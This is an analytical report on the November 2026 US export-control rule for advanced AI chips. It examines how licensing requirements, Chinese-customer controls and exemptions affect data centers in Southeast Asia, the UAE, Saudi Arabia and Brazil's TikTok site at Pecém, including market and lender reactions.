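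Half of 1.4 GW is 700 megawatts (MW). A group of H100s just large enough to cross the November 2026 rule's threshold draws about 1 MW, so 700 MW could in theory hold hundreds of such groups. The real number is probably much smaller, because many data centers store files or run websites on ordinary processors. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites industry sources who say some Malaysian sites host social media and online shopping services. Part of that work may fall under the exemption for recommender systems.

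Planned capacity is far larger. In early November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani put the maximum power demand of Malaysia's 117 data center projects at about 23,500 MW. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that only 55 of them were operating. If both power figures are right, existing capacity is about 6 percent of what developers have planned. Any advanced chips for the remaining capacity will arrive under the new rule.

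Developers would probably never have built all of it, whatever the United States did. In November 2025, The Edge Malaysia reported that data centers were using roughly 600 MW, about 47 percent of their declared maximum demand of 1,276 MW. Malaysia's Energy Commission suspected that some applications for power were speculative.

A former project manager in Shanghai gave Mustaffa a possible reason. He said operators sign up for large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, and may reserve half of it for Chinese clients. The expected profit can be greater than the penalty for not using the power. He thought up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rule. This is one unnamed person's guess, and it may include projects that would have failed anyway.

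Figures for the other three countries are harder to compare:

| Country | Best available figure | Date | Main problem with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | About 1.4 GW of capacity; 23.5 GW maximum demand for all 117 projects | November 2026 | Some planned projects may be speculative |
| Singapore | More than 70 data centers with over 1.4 GW; at least 300 MW more planned | 2024 | Does not separate AI from other computing |
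| Thailand | 42 data centers with 3.4 GW, worth about $22.6 billion | February 2026 | Probably includes unfinished projects |
| Indonesia | Market worth $2.81 billion | 2025 | Gives no power capacity |

The Singapore figures come from a government plan. The Thailand and Indonesia figures come from a Reuters report, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble* (Latiff and Kok, 2026). Thailand's 3.4 GW is probably not all running, since that would give the country more than twice Malaysia's working capacity.

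There is no reliable public count of advanced chips in any of the four countries, and no good estimate of the Chinese share outside Malaysia. Malaysia does not license chip imports, so the chips there can't be counted from import licences, and nobody has shown how many of Megaspeed's GPUs are in the country.

### Renting to Chinese companies

A Chinese company can rent chips in Southeast Asia through several layers of other companies. Tan cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. In that arrangement, YTL would provide the building and power, Speedmatrix would provide the servers, and Alibaba would use them.

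The report does not show that any of those chips left Malaysia, and renting them to Alibaba would not in itself have required a US license at the time.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to rent about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would own and install them. Nvidia responded that the export rules allowed companies to build clouds outside the controlled countries. BIS had also treated rentals as permitted for years.

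At 36,000 TPP each, those chips would total about 1.3 billion TPP:

36,000 × 36,000 = 1,296,000,000

That is 108 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Any of the chips that had not shipped when the rule took effect probably need a license now, both because they are going to Malaysia and because ByteDance would use them. The license requirement for Malaysia would apply even if ByteDance used them only for recommender systems.

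In a smaller Indonesian case, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta, where INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, would use them. According to the report, the deal was lawful as long as INF Tech did not use the chips for Chinese military intelligence or weapons programs. INF Tech said it did no military research.

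Those chips total roughly 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. If INF Tech is still using them for AI development, BIS expects the data center to get a license by about 17 February 2027, even though it didn't need one when the arrangement began.

Some Chinese customers work on site rather than remotely. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data and used Nvidia servers there to build AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was looking into the report. A check on whether the servers were still in Malaysia would have found nothing wrong, because only the data and the models crossed the border.

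### How did investors and lenders react?

Shares in Malaysian data center companies began falling before BIS announced the rule. In the week to 13 November, YTL Power, the part of YTL that runs its data centers, lost about an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit (about $1.35 billion). Teoh reports that investors were trying to work out how much business YTL Power did with Megaspeed.

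BIS announced the rule on 16 November. The next day, shares in YTL Power fell by nearly another 10 percent and those in its parent company by 8 percent, according to Latiff and Kok. Shares in construction companies and Tenaga Nasional, the national electricity company, also fell. Some suppliers in Japan and Taiwan lost more than 5 percent.

Shares in two smaller Malaysian engineering companies, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by more than 19 percent at their lowest points that day, according to The Edge Malaysia, as cited in EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Five data center stocks fell far enough to trigger a suspension of intraday short selling, according to The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026).

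The fall in engineering and construction shares suggests that investors worried about future projects as well as existing tenants. Contractors lose nothing directly when a completed data center loses a Chinese customer, but they need developers to keep building.

A one-day fall in share prices does not reliably predict the eventual damage. In July 2025, Malaysian shares also dropped on reports that the United States was drafting chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand. NationGate, which assembles servers, fell 14 percent in a day, according to EdgeProp. BIS did not issue that draft, and the boom continued for more than a year.

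Some foreign companies would have fared better under the draft than under the November 2026 rule. RHB Research, part of a Malaysian bank, noted that the draft would have let companies based in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries keep shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a license for a few months. The November rule's exemption has no time limit, but it covers only American companies.

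Banks may have a bigger effect than shareholders. Three days before BIS announced the rule, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. Lenders can now read the rule, but they still do not know which license applications BIS will approve.

A data center cannot earn money from AI computing without chips, so lenders have good reason to wait. An investment banker working on some of the stalled deals said that once the United States starts investigating a company, "no lender will touch you". If so, an operator could lose its financing over an allegation it later disproves.

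Some investors are still willing to fund the sector. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective". He thought projects could struggle to get funding if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with US rules.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has good reason to protect its data center industry. Data centers made up 0.4 percent of the country's approved investment in 2021, while data centers and cloud computing together made up 35.2 percent (123.5 billion ringgit, or about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. Malaysia also wants to keep both American and Chinese investors. The United States was its largest source of foreign investment across all industries in those nine months, and China was roughly level with Singapore in second place.

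In July 2025 the Malaysian government introduced its first major measure, requiring permits to export high-performance American chips or to transship or send them through Malaysia. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping, according to Fortune (2025).

This gives Malaysian officials a chance to stop chips being smuggled out through their ports, but it does not affect customers who use the chips over a network. The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025), a Reuters analysis, also pointed out that Chinese data centers could still import American chips for use inside Malaysia. Malaysian law allowed this, but US law already required a license to supply those data centers with the chips.

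In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement in which it promised to align with US export controls through its own domestic procedures, in return for better tariff treatment. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the deal in February 2026, which left the agreement's future in doubt. Malaysia still has a reason to cooperate, because its data centers need American chips.

After the Megaspeed scandal broke in November 2026, Malaysia took a harder position within two weeks. On 10 November, Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had received no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later, his ministry was checking whether chips had left the country, and on 18 November he said data centers should comply with the new US rule.

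Johari said Malaysia had received no evidence that Malaysian tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules, and that it would need to see shipping documents before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he added, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said the rule was good for investors because it gave them clear direction, but Malaysia was still asking Washington how it applied to data center services for third parties.

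BIS then added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would be involved in diversion. On 24 November, the Malaysian government said its investment agency would advise all data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services.

Malaysia is advising landlords to give up business that US law may allow. The Entity List does not normally stop a landlord from leasing an empty room to a listed company.

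A landlord that follows the advice still has to deal with the tenant's servers. If Speedmatrix left a data center, it would now need a US license to sell its servers to another Malaysian company. Buyers would also want evidence that the servers were not connected to an earlier violation. Working chips could sit unused for months while the companies sorted this out.

BIS listed one of the seven companies, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, but it is Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. The Malaysian ministry replied that the company was not Malaysian and did not operate or rent data centers in Malaysia. The listing publicly connects Indonesia to the Megaspeed case, although BIS cited a risk and did not state that it had found the company diverted chips.

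### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls, but after BIS announced the rule, its ministries said they "do not condone" companies using their association with Singapore to get around those controls. The ministries were also looking for ways to help Singaporean businesses get "trusted access" to the chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

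Singapore's companies may need that help even without Chinese customers, because they cannot use the exemption for American companies. The ministries have not said what trusted access would involve. It could mean an approved-buyer scheme or faster licenses, but BIS would have to agree to either.

Singapore also has many companies with Chinese origins. Some Chinese companies have moved their legal base there to reduce the risks of US-China tension, a practice critics call "Singapore-washing". A company cannot avoid the headquarters test by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, but the test may no longer apply if the whole group has really moved its headquarters and parent company there.

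The November 2026 rule makes such a move less useful. The group still needs a license to buy advanced chips for Singapore or any of the other four named countries. It might be able to rent them more freely than a company headquartered in China. But data centers must now check for Chinese ownership and control, so it could expect questions about its owners.

The Thai and Indonesian governments appear to have said little in public about the rule. In a July 2025 trade statement with the United States, Indonesia agreed in general terms to cooperate on export controls, without specifying whether it would introduce its own permits or leave enforcement to BIS. Operators in both countries should base their plans on the US rule and watch for local requirements, particularly if they expect to move chips to a neighboring country.

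### Three operators in Johor

The rule can affect neighboring data centers very differently. Suppose three companies operate similar buildings in the same part of Johor. One is American, one is Malaysian with no Chinese parent, and one belongs to a Chinese group. The table assumes that none of them is on a BIS list and that no other exception applies.

| Plan | American company | Malaysian company | Chinese-owned company |
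|---|---|---|---|
| Buy H100s for local customers | No license if the seller reports | License, decided case by case | License, normally refused |
| Buy 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | License, decided case by case | License, decided case by case | License, normally refused |
| Lease space to an American company that brings its own chips for local customers | No license if the chip seller reports | No license if the chip seller reports | Probably no license if the chip seller reports |

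American cloud companies have the clearest advantage. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were all developing cloud regions in Malaysia, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Can Strengthen Local Technology If US AI Chip Export Restrictions Are Enforced*. They can keep adding chips for local customers while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS approval. A customer choosing a provider in early 2027 may prefer an American company simply because it can promise a delivery date.

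Malaysian builders can benefit from this too. When investors were worried about the 2025 draft, the stockbroker Kenanga thought the construction company Gamuda might be less affected because it worked for large American technology companies. The same reasoning applies now, provided the American companies keep building.

**The Malaysian company** loses the most compared with its position in October 2026. YTL Power, for example, opened a Johor data center in 2025 that uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Choy, 2025, *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*). If YTL wants to add more chips, its supplier now has to apply to BIS, which could review the application more closely if YTL has a record of renting to large Chinese companies.

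Nvidia also limits its cloud partners' Chinese business, which Teoh says can make up at most 49 percent of the services they offer. If about half of Malaysia's capacity serves Chinese customers, some partners may already be near or above that limit. Those above it would have to reduce their Chinese business even if BIS licensed it.

The Malaysian company can reduce its exposure by renting out space and electricity instead of chips. If Microsoft installs its own servers in the building, Microsoft is the chip buyer and the exemption should apply. The Malaysian company would earn less than a company selling AI computing, but it would not have to pay for chips or apply for a license to buy them.

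The headquarters test had already put **the Chinese-owned company** in the worst position, so the new requirement for Malaysia changes less for it. After BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test still applied, analysts cited in Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* thought most of the country's data center industry was protected for now, but saw a greater risk for some businesses if the largest Chinese cloud companies slowed down.

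If this operator bought H100s without a license after November 2023, serving only Malaysian customers would not correct the original purchase, and BIS's assurance to bona fide operators may not cover it.

The Chinese-owned company could also become a landlord. The headquarters test applies to parties to the chip transaction, and a landlord that neither buys nor receives the servers should not count as one. The company would have to make sure the shipping documents did not name it as the recipient. Even then, an American tenant might choose a Malaysian-owned building to avoid having to explain a Chinese-owned landlord to BIS.

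## How secure are the Gulf's licensed chips?

Advanced chips already running in the UAE and Saudi Arabia are fairly secure, as long as their owners meet the conditions of their BIS approval. Buyers in both countries have generally needed US licenses since late 2023, so an operator there should have approval documents that a Malaysian operator lacks. Most of the Gulf's exposure is in chips that have not yet arrived. Both countries plan sites that would need hundreds of thousands of chips, and sellers can deliver them only while Washington keeps approving the exports. The UAE's main AI company, G42, can currently buy without a license, but that permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the company becomes American or BIS approves it again.

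### The validated end-user program

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) gave data centers an alternative to individual licenses. From October 2024, the bureau could vet a data center once, then let sellers ship to it under a general authorization. Export Compliance Daily (2024) described this as an extension of an older program for trusted foreign companies.

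The vetting was demanding. An applicant had to tell BIS who its current and expected customers were, explain how it protected its building and network, and accept on-site reviews. BIS also wanted assurances from the host government.

Three months later, BIS replaced this with two new types of status in the AI Diffusion Rule. The official notice *New BIS License Types* describes a "universal" type, which let a company build data centers anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and a "national" type, which covered one country at a time. Under the criteria in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an applicant needed a record of securing large data centers and complying with US export law, or a credible plan to do so. BIS also considered human rights.

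There appears to be no public record of BIS approving any data center under either version. Companies had little time to seek approval, because BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it.

The program's survival is doubtful. Its criteria were still in the published regulations in August 2026, but the November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had created the program's universal and national types. BIS also amended part 748 of the EAR, which contains the program, but its summary of the changes does not mention the program. The 2024 version may therefore be back in force, but this is too uncertain for operators to rely on when ordering chips.

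### Microsoft, G42 and China

BIS gave some of its first large approvals for the UAE to Microsoft, which works closely with G42. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. American officials had long worried about the company's Chinese connections. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. He alleged that its chief executive had ties to companies that support the Chinese military, which G42 denied.

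By then G42 was already cutting its ties to China. In late 2023 it told reporters that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and in February 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its holdings in China, including shares in ByteDance. Two months later Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the two companies signed a security agreement developed with both governments.

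Axios reported in December 2024 that, as one condition on its chips, Microsoft had to keep people who worked for Chinese organizations, or who were on the Entity List, out of its UAE facility. Unlike the November 2026 rule, this condition had no minimum amount of computing power, so admitting a single contractor who worked for a Chinese organization could have put Microsoft in breach.

Microsoft published its totals in November 2025. It said the Biden administration had licensed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for the UAE, and that the Trump administration had approved another 60,400 that September. If Microsoft compared the chips by TPP, the total is:

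(21,500 + 60,400) × 4,992 = about 409 million TPP

That is roughly 26,000 H100s, or about half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country through 2027.

### From the campus agreement to G42's first chips

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, officials signed an agreement to build a 5 GW AI campus there, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. Its central project is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Reuters reported that a draft agreement would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. The governments left that number out of their announcements, but the White House said that the UAE would fund American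 data centers at least as large and powerful as its own.

Sellers still needed licenses after the signing. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that, after Abu Dhabi set out its plans to invest in the United States, BIS had licensed some chip sales for American companies' projects in the UAE but none for G42.

G42 had to wait until 19 November, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are improved Blackwell chips. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received the same allowance. Even if a GB300 counts for only the 40,000 TPP of the earlier GB200, each allowance was 1.4 billion TPP, nearly twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed either country in three years.

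The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that BIS would monitor, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). The Commerce Department's announcement did not specify the requirements, although BIS has published its customer-screening conditions for chip sales to China. A lender to G42 or Humain would therefore have to ask for the license to learn what could put the borrower in breach.

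The allowance was also small beside the plans. In October 2026 Humain announced a project with about 27,000 processors and 84 MW of capacity, or 3.1 kilowatts for each processor. At that rate, G42's allowance would use:

35,000 × 3.1 kW = about 109 MW

That is about a ninth of Stargate UAE and 2 percent of the whole campus.

### The UAE's list of approved buyers

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. This would normally have ended the license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement for everyone except a list of approved buyers. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrected press reports that the chips were license-free for the whole country.

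The table shows who needs a license for new advanced chips in the two countries, assuming that no large Chinese customer will use them and no other exception applies. The UAE entries come from the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Buyer | License needed? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agency | No | No expiry date |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle or xAI, in the UAE | No | No expiry date; covers subsidiaries |
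| G42 or its cloud company Core42 | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investor | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other Emirati companies | Yes | Can ask BIS to add them to the list |
| Humain | Yes | Authorized in 2025 for up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| American company in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Its place on the UAE list does not help |

BIS set no limit on how many chips approved buyers can receive. But the final recipient and every end user must be on the list, so G42 cannot buy processors for an unlisted Emirati company. The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors.

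Since July, G42 could lawfully have received chips without a license. To prove that such a delivery was lawful, it would have to show that it was on the list when the chips shipped. Any chips it received earlier under its 2025 license presumably still carry that license's conditions, so identical racks in the same hall could be subject to different terms.

BIS did not explain in the rule what G42 and Core42 would have to do to "become U.S. companies". Moving their headquarters to the United States might be enough, or BIS might also expect American owners to take control, which would be a much larger concession from a company with close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers. If G42 moved its headquarters, it might also qualify for the exemption for American companies in Malaysia and the other four countries that BIS named in November.

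G42 and Core42 can apply to stay on the list if they remain Emirati. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS can also extend the permission by publishing a notice. The deadline is therefore manageable for a company that Washington favors, but more of a problem for a bank deciding in early 2027 whether to finance a data hall that will receive its chips in 2028.

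The November 2026 rule made it less clear whether unlisted Emirati companies need licenses for the stronger chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that in July BIS kept their license requirement by relying on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. In November BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement and restored the older one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, none of which now includes the UAE. BIS presumably meant these companies to still need licenses, since it presented the November requirements as additions to the existing ones. A seller should check the amended text of § 742.6 before shipping to one of these companies without a license.

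### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

Saudi Arabia has no comparable list and remains in Country Group D:4. Hancock reports that on the day Humain was authorized to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, the company said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The authorization covers about 6 percent of that total.

Authorization also does not mean that chips have arrived. Some of the best public evidence that Humain has working advanced chips concerns AMD, a competitor of Nvidia. In August, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AMD's MI355X processors were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". The companies did not name those customers in their announcement, but Humain is evidently already selling computing power abroad.

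Humain's October 2026 project would use Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips from the end of the year and its newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The 27,000 processors might fit within the 2025 allowance if Humain has used little of it elsewhere. But the allowance is for the "equivalent" of GB300s, so a more powerful Vera Rubin chip probably uses more of it than a GB300 does.

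Fifty of the 84 MW are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That should make the project easier to defend in Washington, but it still needs a license because BIS's new exemption for American companies covers only the five named countries.

As a result, American operators face different rules for the same chips in different countries. Amazon can install H100s in Malaysia without a license if its supplier files reports, and in the UAE because it is on the list. In Saudi Arabia, where Amazon planned to launch a cloud project in 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*), its supplier needs a license. xAI faces the same requirement for the 500 MW data center it plans to build with Humain. That site could hold about 160,000 processors at 3.1 kilowatts each, more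 than four times Humain's allowance.

### Objections to the UAE's status

BIS justified its trust in the UAE by citing the country's status as a major defense partner, its own export-control system and its help in the 2026 war with Iran. BIS also has an export control officer based there. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the easier access to chips as a reward for that help. If so, the easier access is weak evidence of how well Emirati data centers screen their customers.

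Critics have also raised MGX's connection to the president's family business. MGX used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked BIS's promise to review MGX's applications favorably and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The White House has denied that the family's businesses create a conflict of interest.

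The timing does not prove that the investment influenced BIS, and there were strategic reasons to favor the UAE. But the dispute is a risk for MGX either way, because a later administration could reverse the promise without finding that MGX had misused any chips. The promise is one sentence in BIS's explanation of the July rule, and BIS did not put MGX on the list.

A separate objection is that G42 could rent computing power to Chinese companies. Mattone (2026) reported this concern in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, soon after BIS allowed unlimited sales to G42. The company's earlier concessions do not fully address the concern, since a company can sell its Chinese shares and remove its Huawei equipment but still accept Chinese customers.

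*US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports Core42's defense of the decision. The company argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security, and its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate". Nobody outside the companies and the two governments can easily test the security claim while the security conditions are private. But no public prosecution has alleged that chips went to China through G42 or Humain.

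### Chinese customers in the Gulf

The November 2026 rule partly addresses the worry about renting. None of the five countries it names is in the Gulf, but its control on large Chinese customers applies in every foreign country. BIS put that control in part 744 of the EAR, and it had already said in July that being on the UAE list "does not overcome" that part's requirements. G42 and Microsoft therefore need licenses for new chips if they know that Chinese companies will use the data center above the rule's threshold.

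The threshold is tiny compared with these projects, at less than 1 percent of the computing power in G42's 2025 allowance. The threshold can apply across linked data centers, so G42 could not safely avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several halls on the Abu Dhabi campus.

Humain's existing license does not cover a new Chinese tenant, though Humain might assume it does. Humain would have to meet both the new control and the license's own conditions, which may forbid any Chinese access. The 90-day provision for existing Chinese customers also applies in the Gulf.

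The UAE's government also risks losing the higher status it received only in July, because BIS may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. If one careless data center led to a downgrade, companies with no connection to AI could lose easier access to American goods, since the July change also covered equipment for aviation, oil and gas.

### An American operator or a state-backed company?

If Microsoft or G42 let an unauthorized Chinese company use some of its licensed chips in Abu Dhabi, BIS could suspend or revoke the license without notice, on top of the usual fines and possible criminal charges.

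Those penalties are easier to enforce against Microsoft because its headquarters, executives and most of its assets are in the United States, where investigators can demand its records. A serious violation in Abu Dhabi could also threaten its much larger business elsewhere. Microsoft therefore has strong reasons to stop the access quickly. If it had to close the site, it could move customers to another country and might be able to ship the chips home.

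G42 is harder to punish directly, so BIS would rely more on withholding future chips. It could remove G42 from the approved list or put it on the Entity List. Either step would also hurt Nvidia, Microsoft and the American partners in Stargate UAE, and strain relations with the UAE, a military ally. Washington would probably prefer to correct a minor breach quietly. After a major breach, G42 would have fewer alternatives than Microsoft because so much of G42's future capacity is on one campus.

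BIS can change its policy without finding a breach. It issued both the July and November rules without prior public comment, and another administration could shorten the UAE list just as quickly. Chips already in place could normally keep running, but a large campus needs a constant supply of replacement chips even after it is full. Five gigawatts can power about 1.6 million processors at 3.1 kilowatts each. Replacing them every five years would take about 320,000 a year, or nine times G42's 2025 allowance.

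Analysts have so far expected delays more than cancellations. After Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals were safe because they rested on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts but watch more closely how customers used the chips. Both spoke before the chief executive returned. Members of Congress were also trying to add chip-control bills to the annual defense bill. One, the Chip Security Act, would require sellers to build location checks into exported chips, including those sold to buyers that need no license.

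An American operator is the safer choice for keeping US approval, but it leaves the host country more dependent on Washington. US officials can order Microsoft to stop serving a customer in Abu Dhabi at short notice. They would find it harder to stop G42 from running chips it already owns, although they could block it from getting more. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each use both American and local operators. If relations with Washington worsened, the locally operated chips would probably keep running longer, but the American-operated ones would be easier to replace.

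## Why was Brazil named, and what does that mean for Latin America?

BIS has not explained why it named Brazil, saying only that all five countries carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Brazilian commentators point to a large data center that a local company is building for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Neither of the rule's main exemptions from the new license requirement would cover that project, and banks have already held up a $1.2 billion loan for it. Ordinary buyers in Mexico, Chile and Argentina still need no license, but the worldwide control on large Chinese customers applies there too.

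### What BIS says and what others suspect

BIS did not mention any of the five countries in its press release. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, notes that BIS names no Brazilian company in the rule and offers no evidence specific to Brazil. Queiroz concludes that BIS acted as a precaution and has not publicly shown that Brazilian companies sent chips to China.

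The smuggling cases described earlier do not involve Brazil either, so the public evidence that it is a diversion route is thin.

Another possible explanation is the TikTok data center under construction at Pecém, a port in the northeastern state of Ceará. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) calls the project the most likely reason Brazil is on the list. Souza's newspaper column *Data center no Brasil* also uses the project as an example and argues that the rule targets the computing power Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

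This theory has some support, because naming Brazil changes the licensing rules for the project. Under the worldwide control alone, a Brazilian company that bought chips to run TikTok's video recommendations might not have needed a license, since BIS exempts recommender systems from that control. Now it needs one because the chips are going to Brazil.

But the theory fits poorly with BIS's stated reasons. If ByteDance uses the chips in Ceará, as everyone expects, nobody has diverted them. BIS also says recommender systems do not pose the same threat as other AI computing, so it would be odd to add a whole country to the list to stop one. And if BIS feared that ByteDance would train language models at Pecém, the worldwide control already covers that. BIS may have worried, though it has not said so, that some of the chips for such a large site would end up elsewhere.

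### The TikTok data center

Omnia, a Brazilian data center company owned by the investment group Pátria, is building the site with the renewable energy company Casa dos Ventos. Monteiro (2026), in *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok*, puts the planned investment at about 200 billion reais by 2035, or roughly $37 billion at late-2025 exchange rates.

The complex will have 300 MW of capacity, about a fifth of the current total for Malaysia's data centers, and will be ByteDance's largest outside China. *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa* (Ximenes, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on the loan to Omnia. Around September, banks including BNP Paribas, Citigroup, Santander and two Chinese state banks began offering parts of the loan to other lenders, expecting to finish in November. After BIS announced the rule, some banks that had already approved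 the credit stopped and began new reviews of the regulatory risk.

Chip supply matters to the banks even if their loans pay only for buildings and power equipment. If ByteDance cannot get the processors it wants, it may need less of the site, and Omnia would have less rent to repay the loans.

InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026) reports that construction is continuing. Machado da Costa's *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* (2026) reports that the delay resembles what has happened in Asia, where the restrictions have affected a $480 million financing linked to ByteDance.

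The project also faces a legal problem unrelated to export controls. On 10 September, federal prosecutors announced a lawsuit to keep the data center from operating until a full environmental impact study and a consultation with the Anacé, an Indigenous people, are complete. Federal public defenders joined the suit. Omnia did not expect it to slow the work, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Omnia segue cronograma de Data Center do TikTok no Ceará* (2026). The lawsuit could also give banks a reason to wait, although Bloomberg attributes the delay to the US rule.

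### Would an exemption cover it?

The exemption for American companies does not apply, because Omnia is Brazilian and ByteDance is Chinese. Pátria's shares trade on Nasdaq, but a US listing does not count as a US headquarters.

BIS attached the recommender exemption only to the worldwide control on Chinese customers. An exporter sending H100s to Omnia therefore needs a license even if the chips will only recommend videos, which is what TikTok is best known for.

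Even for the worldwide control, the exemption may cover only part of the site. It applies only to computing that a customer uses "exclusively" for commercial recommender systems, and only if someone files the required reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). A service like TikTok also uses AI to detect banned videos, translate captions and generate visual effects. BIS has not said whether it would count any of these uses as part of a recommender system.

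It would not take many chips for this to matter. Suppose H100s doing other work used just 1 percent of the site's power:

300 MW × 1% = 3 MW

That is enough for roughly three times the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP.

ByteDance said earlier this year that the site would support TikTok only in markets outside the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and that it was not building the site for AI training. That addresses only part of BIS's concern, which is that large amounts of computing power could be used for "training or running" advanced models. ByteDance could train a chatbot in China and run it from Ceará without contradicting its statement about training, but the chatbot would fall outside the exemption.

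The effect of naming Brazil also depends on who buys the chips. If ByteDance buys them, little has changed, because ByteDance already needed a license that BIS normally refuses. If Omnia buys them and rents them to ByteDance, Omnia's supplier now needs a license too, but BIS will review that application case by case. A source told Bloomberg that exporters such as Nvidia can still seek licenses for Brazilian data centers with Chinese customers.

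Ximenes mentions another possible way out, describing the exemption as one for lower-cost technology of the kind social media companies typically use. The exemption depends on what the chips do, not their price, but cheaper hardware could still help because processors too weak to count as advanced chips fall outside both new license requirements. ByteDance could store and deliver videos with ordinary processors, and perhaps run some of its recommendations on them. That might let the project continue with far less AI computing than 300 MW could power.

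### Brazil's other projects

Brazil has Latin America's largest data center market, but much of its AI capacity is still planned or under construction. The new rule will apply to the chips imported for those projects.

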